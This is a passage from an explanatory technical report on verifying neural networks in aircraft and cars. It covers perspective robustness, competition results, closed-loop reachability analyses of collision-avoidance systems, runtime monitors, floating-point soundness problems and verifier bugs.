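The method uses these formulas to calculate how each pixel's brightness depends on the angle, then encloses the resulting curve between straight-line segments. An engine can then pass these bounds through the network. In one example, the camera turns by up to 10 degrees while facing a stop sign, and one pixel changes from black to white to grey.

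Local robustness would have to let this pixel take any brightness, independently of its neighbours. The homography method makes every pixel depend on the same angle, much as values in a zonotope depend on shared noise terms, so it excludes a huge number of images that no camera could take.

The method doesn't depend on a trained generator being accurate, but it makes other assumptions. The surface must be flat unless the camera only rotates, the lens distortion must be known, and nothing can block the view as the camera moves. Each proof also starts from one photograph, so it covers new viewpoints of that scene but not fog or a different runway.

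Durand and colleagues used the method on networks from VNN-COMP and on a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible. They found that some of the competition networks were systematically vulnerable to changes in perspective, and that the runway classifier was also vulnerable to camera motion. A network that handles pixel noise well can therefore still fail when the camera turns slightly.

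### Vision-based landing

Landing systems often use a network to find keypoints in the image, such as the runway corners, and then calculate the aircraft's position from them. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset for such systems, describes work by Kouvaros and colleagues that used verification to give robustness guarantees for keypoint networks. It also notes that research on vision-based landing typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describes in detail the conditions the system is meant for. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the images used in a robustness proof represent real approaches.

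*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that formal analysis cannot be applied directly to neural networks, so in practice engineers often just evaluate them on images kept out of training. The claim about formal analysis is too strong, since engines can sometimes prove robustness, but it is closer to the truth when the goal is to show that a network will find every runway, because nobody can specify that property.

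The landing network in that paper is a vision transformer, a type that engines still handle poorly. Akinwande and colleagues compared how well engines could verify three networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle, allowing 10 hours on a graphics chip for each.

| Network | Weights and biases | Cells proved safe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention layers | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
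| Large, with attention layers | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The large network was the hardest to verify but the most accurate. Choosing the convolutional network because it is easier to verify would more than double the average error.

### What the 2026 competition results cover

VNN-COMP 2026 included several benchmarks with camera images. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results, which no other engine beat on any of these benchmarks.

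| Network | Proved | Violated | Undecided | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing controller with generator | 59 | 1 | 0 | Position, heading, two latent variables |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 8 | 12 | 1 | Distance, four latent variables |
| Indoor object classifiers | 93 | 6 | 1 | Camera position or angle, by a tiny amount |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 | Pixels, within set limits |
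| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 | Every pixel, by up to 1 to 15 levels |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 | Between one pixel and all of them |

The taxiing benchmark uses the joined network from Katz and colleagues. Each of its 60 questions is whether the network's output stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula, which researchers could then use in place of the network when they analyse the aircraft's motion. The questions do not cover whether the aircraft stays on the runway. Nine engines settled all 60, although one of those engines, SobolBox, only samples inputs.

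The vehicle benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the image. The estimate has to stay close to the distance given to the generator. It did not for 12 of the 21 questions, but the verdict doesn't show which part was at fault. The generator may have placed the vehicle at the wrong distance, or the other network may have produced a wrong estimate from an accurate image.

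The camera-motion result covers only very small movements. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 0.00001 metres in less than a microsecond. The benchmark also gives each pixel a separate range, so the engine ignores how pixels change together, which the homography method takes into account.

YOLO is a widely used object detector. The competition's version has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. It proposes 845 bounding boxes, and the property requires at least one of them to still identify the same object with enough confidence. As described, the property doesn't require that box to be in the right place or forbid false detections elsewhere. A car would need both guarantees to brake at the right time and avoid braking unnecessarily.

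The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning they restrict many of their values to -1 and 1 to save memory and energy. The best of them labelled 96% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark uses three images for each of three networks and tries five limits on the change to each pixel (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255). Questions with a limit of 5 or more can account for at most 27 of the 36 violations, so at least nine of the 18 questions with a limit of 1 or 3 were also violated. Changes of about 1% of that scale were therefore enough to cause errors.

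The lack of proofs on this benchmark may be partly because at most nine of the properties could be true. Binarised networks are also hard to bound tightly with linear functions, because their activation function jumps from -1 to 1 and a straight line can't closely approximate a jump.

VGG-16 has 138 million weights and biases, far more than the other networks in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Some of these let only one randomly chosen pixel change. With so few inputs varying, most of the network's neurons probably stay on or stay off throughout. At the other extreme, all 150,528 input values could change, but Ladner and colleagues do not say by how much.

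The changes were probably very small. α,β-CROWN could not settle 23 of 200 local robustness questions on a photograph classifier with only 3.6 million weights, so it would be unlikely to prove everything about a network almost 40 times larger under similar conditions. The VGG-16 result shows that an engine can process a network of this size, but not that the network withstands changes a driver would notice.

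### How far away are driving networks?

No one seems to have published a proof about a camera network in a production car. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion weights, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16. A single full-HD colour image contains 6.2 million numbers, about 40 times as many as VGG-16 takes as input, and a self-driving car may combine images from several cameras with earlier frames.

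End-to-end networks are large, but an image generator could make it easier to write properties for them. The generator takes the distance to the car ahead as an input, so a property can refer to that distance even if the driving network never calculates it. For example, an engineer could require strong braking for every generated image of a stationary car 10 metres ahead. The emergency braking studies already check whether the car stops in time, without relying on a rule about the distance estimate.

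Traffic is much harder to describe this way than an empty runway. The taxiing study needed 16,384 cells for two quantities, the aircraft's position and heading. Adding one pedestrian with a position and a velocity, each in two dimensions, would bring the total to six quantities and about 4.4 trillion cells at the same resolution. The generator would also have to produce convincing images of pedestrians, which is far harder than producing a few white lines on a runway. Cai and colleagues say that higher-resolution images, more latent variables and video would all require further progress.

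### Probabilistic guarantees

For networks that are too large to verify, NNV's probabilistic mode offers a statistical guarantee instead, and n2v has a similar mode. Both use conformal methods, which work from samples and don't need to analyse the network's layers. A simple version goes like this:

1. Choose how to draw inputs, for example by adding random noise to a photograph.
2. Run the network on some of these inputs and take the average output as a centre.
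3. Run it on 999 new inputs and measure how far each output is from the centre.
4. Draw a region around the centre that is just large enough to contain all 999 outputs.
5. Check whether the whole region meets the output condition.

If someone draws one more input the same way, its output is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 distances. The chance that it is the farthest, and so lies outside the region, is at most 1 in 1,000. An unlucky set of samples could still give a region that is too small. For 99.9% confidence that the region covers at least 99.9% of outputs, the engine needs about 6,900 samples.

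The number of samples the method needs does not depend on how many weights the network has, so it could in principle work for Alpamayo 1. The samples can also be real photographs, which partly avoids the problem of defining every image of a runway because the photographs take the place of the definition.

In exchange, the engineer gives up certainty about individual inputs. At 30 images per second, an error rate of 0.1% would mean one wrong output every 33 seconds on average.

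As with random tests, the guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the samples. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 6,900 frames from one drive count as far fewer independent samples. No number of summer photographs from Arizona would support the guarantee for snow in Michigan.

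## Does a proof about the network make the vehicle safe?

A proof about a network does not by itself make the vehicle safe, because accidents usually develop over many decisions and the proof covers only one. To show that an aircraft or car stays out of danger, an engine has to analyze the network's decisions and the vehicle's motion together over time. Researchers have done this for small networks and simple models of motion, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about pilots, sensors and other traffic.

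### Why good advice can still end in a collision

The ACAS Xu rule for an intruder close ahead requires a turn but allows either direction. A network could satisfy it by advising a left turn, then a right a second later, then a left again, while the aircraft flew almost straight at the intruder.

Checking one output at a time is called open-loop analysis. Closed-loop analysis also includes what happens after each output:

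1. The vehicle is in some state, such as a position, heading and speed.
2. The network receives this state, or a sensor's estimate of it, and produces an output.
3. The output determines an action, such as turning left at 3 degrees per second.
4. The vehicle moves for a fixed time, often a second or a tenth of a second. This gives a new state, and the loop starts again.

An engine computes reachable sets because it cannot run the loop from every possible starting state. A reachable set contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given time. The engine begins with all the allowed starting states, bounds the network's outputs, and works out every state the vehicle could reach next. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the vehicle is safe for the period analysed. It is also safe at all later times if the set eventually stops changing from one step to the next.

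### Three seconds of car following

Here is an example small enough to work out by hand. A car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The gap between them is d metres, and the rear car is catching up at c metres per second. Once a second, a network with one ReLU chooses how much to brake:

- braking: b = 0.5 · ReLU(c)
- new gap: d - c
- new closing speed: c - b

The gap starts between 20 and 22 metres, and the closing speed starts between 8 and 10. The table compares the exact ranges with those computed using boxes, which store a separate range for each number.

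| Time | Gap, exact | Gap, boxes | Closing speed, exact | Closing speed, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 to 22 | 20 to 22 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 1 second | 10 to 14 | 10 to 14 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| 2 seconds | 5 to 10 | 4 to 11 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
| 3 seconds | 2.5 to 8 | -0.5 to 11 | 1 to 1.25 | -2.25 to 4.5 |

In the first second, the network brakes by 4 to 5. The highest closing speed, 10, always leads to braking of 5, but the boxes also allow it to occur with the weakest braking, 4, which gives a new closing speed of 6. The next step starts from this oversized range and makes it larger. After three seconds the boxes allow a negative gap, meaning a collision, although the cars never get closer than 2.5 metres in that time.

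One remedy is to use shapes that preserve the link between the car's state and the braking. Tran and colleagues explain that NNV does this with star sets, which describe both with the same coefficients. Another remedy is to split the starting range. If the engine analyses closing speeds of 8 to 9 and 9 to 10 separately, it can prove even with boxes that the gap stays at 1 metre or more for the three seconds.

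### Two research systems that stay safe

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer used closed-loop analysis on VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, their research versions of ACAS X. They wanted to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Researchers divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier called ReluVal to find all the advice a network could give in each cell. They then assumed that any of this advice could occur at any point in the cell. The resulting reachable sets are larger than necessary, but they include every state the aircraft could reach.

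The analysis of VerticalCAS used 653,600 cells and 52.5 million queries, which took ReluVal about 5.5 hours of processor time. It began 40 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation. When horizontal separation was lost, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the proof has no time limit.

The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot obeys at once with a set acceleration, such as 12.2 feet per second squared for an ordinary climb. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the acceleration differ from the set value by up to 5 feet per second squared, safety still held, but the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. The proof failed when they allowed a difference of 6 feet per second squared.

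A three-second delay in the pilot's response was a bigger problem. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following older advice might climb past the intruder, and the network would reverse its advice to a climb. This could happen repeatedly until the aircraft came too close. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the analysis then showed that the aircraft stay apart despite the delay.

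HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was much harder to analyse. The analysis took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion questions and 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but only if both aircraft keep a constant speed, the pilot turns at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flies perfectly straight. The model used to create the original table included intruder turns of up to 1 degree per second.

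Even a slight relaxation of the turn rates made the HorizontalCAS proof fail. After the networks were retrained to warn earlier, the proof held with a relaxation of 0.2 degrees per second, but they also gave more alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when position measurements could be off by 5%, because in many cells the network could then advise both a strong left and a strong right turn. They also could not prove it when the intruder was as fast as the other aircraft. Neither failure shows that a collision would happen, because the reachable sets are over-approximations.

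### Collisions with the early ACAS Xu networks

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studied the 45 ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. It assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system. A system that is unsafe under these conditions is unlikely to be safe in real traffic.

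They first changed the system so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. This is called state quantisation. It leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can simply run the network on each one instead of analysing its layers. They then worked backwards from the near collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small sets. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them.
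2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard any state in which the advice would have been different.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which rules out that near collision, or until the path leads back to an intruder more than 60,760 feet away, where the system is not yet active.

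A path of the second kind is a near collision that the rounded system fails to prevent. To rule out rounding as the cause, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft stayed apart, they repeated the search with finer rounding.

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that was also unsafe with the original networks. In one, an aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. When the advice switched, the intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft, so the input for the intruder's direction jumped from -π to π, although its position had hardly changed. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

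Such encounters are rare. In 1.5 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same height, Bak and Tran found about 17 near collisions on average, or one in 88,000. They drew all speeds and directions with equal probability, so this is not an estimate for real traffic. The simulations also missed whole groups of failures. In 150 million of them, no aircraft in a near collision at the same height flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 882.

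### Why the two studies do not conflict

Julian and Kochenderfer found their system safe and Bak and Tran found theirs unsafe, but they asked about different networks and different encounters.

| | HorizontalCAS | Early ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed (feet per second) | 200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 185 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Hidden neurons per network | 125 | 300 |
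| Sensors | Perfect | Perfect |
| Intruder's path | Straight | Straight |
| Result | Proved safe | Near collisions found |

The speeds probably matter most. In HorizontalCAS the intruder is always slightly slower than the aircraft, while many of Bak and Tran's failures involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute. They also proved it safe for any intruder speed if the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 feet per second or more, which took 32 minutes.

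These two safety proofs cover only the rounded system. The original networks could still fail at an input between two rounded values. A manufacturer could close this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, but the proofs would still depend on the assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders.

### What closed-loop tools can do

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition whose neural network category is the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on twelve benchmarks. NNV did not take part, although it had been one of five tools the year before (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

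The tools have to enclose the vehicle's motion, which often follows curves, as well as the network's outputs. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes that can have curved sides. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach enclose motion with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus a range for the remaining error. For the network itself, JuliaReach uses zonotopes and CROWN-Reach uses the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are not fully comparable with those of the other three.

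The table shows the results on nine of the benchmarks, with times in seconds. Where a benchmark has several versions, it shows one.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.5 |
| Driving a simple car to a target | Proved, 8.0 | Proved, 10.5 | Proved, 7.1 |
| Steadying a cart on a spring | Proved, 9.0 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 66 |
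| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 | Proved, 0.6 | Proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum | Undecided | Proved, 67 | Proved, 825 |
| Controlling a body's rotation | Proved, 5.2 | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 7.2 |
| Flying a simplified aeroplane | Violated, 6.8 | Violated, 6.1 | Violated, 1.9 |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | Proved, 412 | Proved, 135 | Undecided |

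The other three benchmarks are VerticalCAS, spacecraft docking and balancing a pole on a cart. No tool has fully solved the last two. In the docking task, simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control. The pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a tool has to follow 500 rounds of the loop, and errors can build up with each one. CORA proved the pole benchmark only with every starting range shrunk to 40% of its original width.

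The violations that the tools found in some versions of VerticalCAS do not necessarily contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof. The benchmark requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, starting 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, so an aircraft can break this rule while it is still far from the intruder horizontally. In one version, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending at 28.5 feet per second. Under the benchmark's limits on acceleration, no advice could keep it 100 feet above the intruder in every case.

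Each network has at most 12 inputs and about a thousand neurons. The tools settled almost exactly the same questions in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. How a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. On the obstacle task, CORA took 412 seconds for a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one of the same size that its developers had trained to be robust.

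### Adaptive cruise control

In the cruise control benchmark, a network controls a car's acceleration to keep it at a safe distance from the car ahead. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and updates its output every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs include the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed of the two cars. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

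The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, and the car ahead begins to brake with a command of 2 metres per second squared. All four tools took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to prove that the gap stays above the safe distance for the next five seconds. The scenario is fairly easy, since the car ahead starts out faster and the gap exceeds the safe distance by at least 27 metres.

In 2020, Tran and colleagues analysed a harder scenario with a similar network. The gap started at about 60 metres, and the braking command was 5 instead of 2. With a simple linear model of the cars' motion, NNV proved the system safe for some starting speeds of the car ahead, such as 29 to 30 metres per second. At starting speeds below 27 metres per second, the gap could fall below the safe distance.

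They then added a small friction term, and the system became unsafe at every starting speed they tried. "Unsafe" here means that the car came too close, not necessarily that it crashed. At 30 metres per second, the friction term changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.05 metres per second squared. Tran and colleagues called the result surprising and noted that the network had been trained on the model without friction. The new model also represented the cars' motion continuously rather than in steps, so friction may not be the only cause. Either way, a closed-loop proof may not hold for even a slightly different model of the same car.

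### Certificates for a whole region

Engineers can avoid the build-up of errors by finding a rule that every step preserves. In the car-following example, one such rule is that d is at least 2c. After one second, the new value of d - 2c is (d - c) - 2(0.5c), which equals the old value. The rule is true for every starting state in the example, so it stays true forever and the gap never reaches zero, whereas the reachable sets covered only three seconds.

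A function that establishes this kind of rule is called a safety certificate. It has to meet two conditions: every state it labels as safe must obey the safety limits, and every safe state must lead to another safe state. A Lyapunov function goes further and shows that the vehicle settles at a target. Its value V(x) is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls with every step:

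V(next(x)) < V(x)

For the closing speed in the example, V = c² works because the speed halves every second, which makes V four times smaller.

For a more complicated vehicle, researchers can train a second network to act as the certificate. They combine it with the controller and the equations of motion in one large network, which an ordinary verifier then checks. The verifier only has to analyse one step, but the conditions must hold for every state in the region.

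The quadrotor drone benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 tests a Lyapunov function, V. The two engines that solved the benchmark, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, each proved 68 of the 80 properties and found the other 12 violated. According to Ladner and colleagues, each property covers a ring of states in which V lies between two random values. A violation probably means that V fails to decrease somewhere in that ring. The drone may still be stable there, since a different Lyapunov function might prove that it is.

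The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them. Proofs about this network apply to the original equations only if someone bounds the approximation error, and to a real drone only if the equations are accurate.

Another benchmark, cersyve, contains 12 safety certificates for common control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved six and found violations in the other six. Each task has two certificates, one with only initial training and one that was improved afterwards. The six proved certificates may be the improved ones, but the published totals do not show whether they are.

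### Monitors and backup controllers

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can limit the harm it might do by adding a runtime monitor, a program that repeatedly checks the vehicle's state or the network's inputs and outputs. If the monitor detects danger, it hands control to a backup controller, which is usually simple enough to verify.

Suppose the backup in the car-following example brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it needs 10² / (2 · 8) = 6.25 metres to stop catching up. If the monitor checks once a second, the gap could shrink by another 10 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the backup whenever the gap is below 16.25 metres. This calculation does not require knowing how the network works, but it assumes that the network does not speed up the car between checks and that the car ahead keeps its speed.

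The switching distance also depends on the brakes. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the backup needs 12.5 metres to stop, and the monitor should switch at 22.5 metres. A monitor set for dry roads would switch too late. Switching too early can also be dangerous, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

A monitor needs accurate information too. If it gets the gap from the same camera network as the controller, both can fail when that network misses a vehicle. Separate sensors reduce this risk, but fog or glare may affect several of them at once. Some monitors instead check for images unlike those used in training. They may catch unfamiliar conditions, but the network can still give a wrong output for an image that looks familiar.

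The backup also needs a safe action to take. A car can often slow down and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and turning away from one aircraft could lead it towards another.

Monitors can be combined with proofs about the network. Julian and Kochenderfer's rule against repeated reversals is a simple example. It overrides the network during flight, and they included it in their reachability analysis, so the result covers both. Analysing the two together becomes difficult with a large driving network. An engineer may be able to prove that the monitor and backup prevent one kind of crash, but the network's behaviour the rest of the time remains unproved.

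## Can an engine's verdict be trusted?

When a leading engine reports a proof, the proof is usually correct. It can still be wrong because engines assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers, because engines contain bugs, or because the software in a vehicle may not compute exactly what the verified file describes. False proofs are more dangerous than false violations because they are harder to expose and could lead an engineer to put a faulty network in an aircraft.

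### How rounding can break a proof

Most networks use 32-bit arithmetic by default, which keeps about seven significant digits. The computer rounds every result to the nearest number it can store, and the gaps between those numbers widen as the numbers grow. Just above 16,777,216, the gap is 2. Here is a network with a single input x, between 0.5 and 1:

- h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216)
- y = h - 16,777,216

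In exact arithmetic y always equals x, so an engine can prove that y is at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic the first sum rounds down to 16,777,216, so y is always 0 and the program breaks the rule on every input, even though the proof is mathematically correct.

Trained networks rarely contain numbers this large, but smaller effects occur in ordinary calculations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. Its output should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The denominator for the larger input should be 16.00000286, but the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381, which makes the result too small.

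Errors of this size matter only when a property holds by a very small margin. An engineer can allow for them by proving a slightly stricter property, for example that the correct label's score leads by at least 0.001 instead of by any amount. The right margin depends on the network, because errors can grow from layer to layer.

Rounding can also affect the engine's own calculations, which is why PyRAT has its safe mode.

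An attacker can exploit these errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard attacked image classifiers checked by Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that the label was robust. They then searched for nearby images that rounding errors would make the network misclassify, and found some inside the range that the verifier had certified as safe.

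A year later, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues designed a network to deceive the same verifier. The network mixed very large and very small numbers, much like the example above, so that an important term vanished from the verifier's calculations. This could hide a backdoor, a pattern in the input that triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen. Changing the network's weights slightly defeated this attack. Both attacks were deliberate, so they are weak evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof by accident.

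### When opposite verdicts both counted as correct

Rounding also makes it hard for the organisers of VNN-COMP to judge counterexamples. Before 2026, they accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem the engines had to solve.

For the small network from the first section, the property "y is at most 2" is true when the inputs lie between -1 and 1, as required. But at x1 = 1.00005 and x2 = 0, just outside that range, y is 2.0001. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, this point would pass as a counterexample. One engine could prove the property for the original range while another found a violation in the slightly wider one, and the organisers could have counted both verdicts as correct.

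The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs. They keep a small tolerance on the output, because a genuine counterexample may narrowly fail the check when a different program runs the network.

To make the check repeatable, the organisers use the same version of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. ONNX Runtime rounds its results too, so a borderline counterexample might pass the organisers' check and fail on another computer.

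### A bug in two engines at once

Engines are complicated programs. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer put their size at more than 20,000 lines of code and consider bugs inevitable. A bug that produces false proofs can go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody knows the right answers to most hard verification problems.

One such bug involved average pooling layers, which slide a small window across an image and keep the average of the values inside it. The auto_LiRPA library, which both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds, treated the window as if it always moved by its own width, and gave no warning when it didn't. For example, a window three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time across a row of five pixels gives three overlapping averages. The library would instead compute bounds for a different layer, in which the window moves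 three pixels at a time.

Engineers sometimes run a second engine to confirm a proof. Running both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have helped here, because the two could make the same mistake.

### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also develop α,β-CROWN, found the bug with their benchmark, SoundnessBench. It contains 206 false properties, each with a planted counterexample that standard attacks miss. They used small networks with at most 75 inputs because they wanted to expose bugs rather than measure speed. Each network also came with ten properties without a planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

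The planted counterexamples are hard to find partly because the network gives the wrong answer only in a tiny region around each one. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues checked for this, changing each input by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the correct label. The table shows how many of the 206 false properties each engine reported as proved.

| Engine | False proofs | Type of network |
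|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh (10), vision transformers (19) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the average pooling bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their engine interacts with the optimisation program Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

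No engine gave a false proof for any of the 137 properties of ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. This suggests engines are most reliable on the kinds of layers researchers have used longest, such as those in ACAS Xu. But a clean record can be misleading, because an engine that leaves many questions undecided has fewer chances to be wrong. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, for example, could not handle the vision transformers at all.

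VNN-COMP has used its own version of SoundnessBench since 2025. Every property in the 2025 version was false, so any claim of proof probably meant a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues point out. A developer could have hidden such a bug by never reporting a proof on this benchmark. The 2026 version seems to include true properties too, since five engines each proved 14 of the 60. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations but gave one wrong result. Vibecheck found 39 and gave no wrong results, while NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight.

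The SAT ReLU benchmark has known answers because its networks encode logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 questions correctly. PyRAT left 11 undecided but made no mistakes. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic engine, was right on 65 and wrong on 14. Rounding may have contributed to its wrong answers, because a solution to a puzzle only just reaches the limit in the property, and a tiny rounding error could make a solvable puzzle seem impossible.

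### Wrong results in 2026

Ladner and colleagues also counted wrong results across the whole regular track, which had 3,373 questions.

| Engine | Wrong results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
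| ACT | 10 | Distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated images of a vehicle ahead |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five engines, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Vibecheck's result is encouraging for an engine that an AI tool mostly wrote.

These counts also include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so they do not show how many false proofs each engine gave. For example, Agate's late bug made its counterexamples invalid, which was fairly harmless because the organisers noticed as soon as they ran the network.

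NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. It correctly proved all but 28 of the 418 true properties in the sentence benchmark, so at least 58 of its 86 errors there concern false properties. For these, it may have wrongly reported a proof, or correctly reported a violation but supplied a faulty counterexample.

The counts of wrong results could also be too low. Unless the right answer is known in advance, the organisers can detect a false proof only if another engine finds a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one wrong result and 3,164 correct ones, but some of those 3,164 could be false proofs that no engine refuted.

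### Two hundred proofs about vision transformers

The biggest unresolved disagreement in 2026 was over the vision transformer benchmark. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. The other five engines reported no violations, so none of their verdicts contradicts ACT's.

Nobody knows whether all 200 properties are true. They may be, since the benchmark's designers had filtered out the violations they could find, in which case ACT may have found a better method for transformers.

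There are good reasons for doubt, though. In 2023 Marabou also reported proofs of everything in the vision transformer benchmark, but its results turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver. ACT had ten wrong results on other benchmarks in 2026. It also did much worse than α,β-CROWN on conventional photograph classifiers, so it would be surprising if it were perfect on transformers, which are usually harder.

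ACT checks itself for bugs by running the network on sample inputs. If any value falls outside the bounds ACT has calculated, those bounds are wrong. The test is useful and takes little computation, but it can miss an error that affects only inputs outside the sample.

Failed attacks would not show that ACT's results are right, although a single valid counterexample would show that they are unsound. Running ACT on the 20 false properties of vision transformers in the original SoundnessBench would be a better test. The competition's version of the benchmark has no transformers, and ACT did not enter the competition.

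### The program in the vehicle

Even a correct proof covers only the network as the engine reads it, usually from an ONNX file. The file lists the layers and weights but does not fix the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because of rounding, that order can change the result. In the first example, (x + 16,777,216) - 16,777,216 gives 0, but x + (16,777,216 - 16,777,216) gives x. Different chips and software libraries may therefore produce different outputs from the same file. Some chips also use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which makes rounding coarser.

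One solution is to verify the finished program instead of the file. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing tools can do this. They collected 912 short C programs, each with a property to check, and about half of the properties were true. The programs ranged from a single activation function to networks with up to 170,000 weights and biases.

They established many of the answers independently. For a function with one input, they could run the program on all of the about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers. They designed other programs, such as networks that encode logic puzzles, so that the answer followed from the construction.

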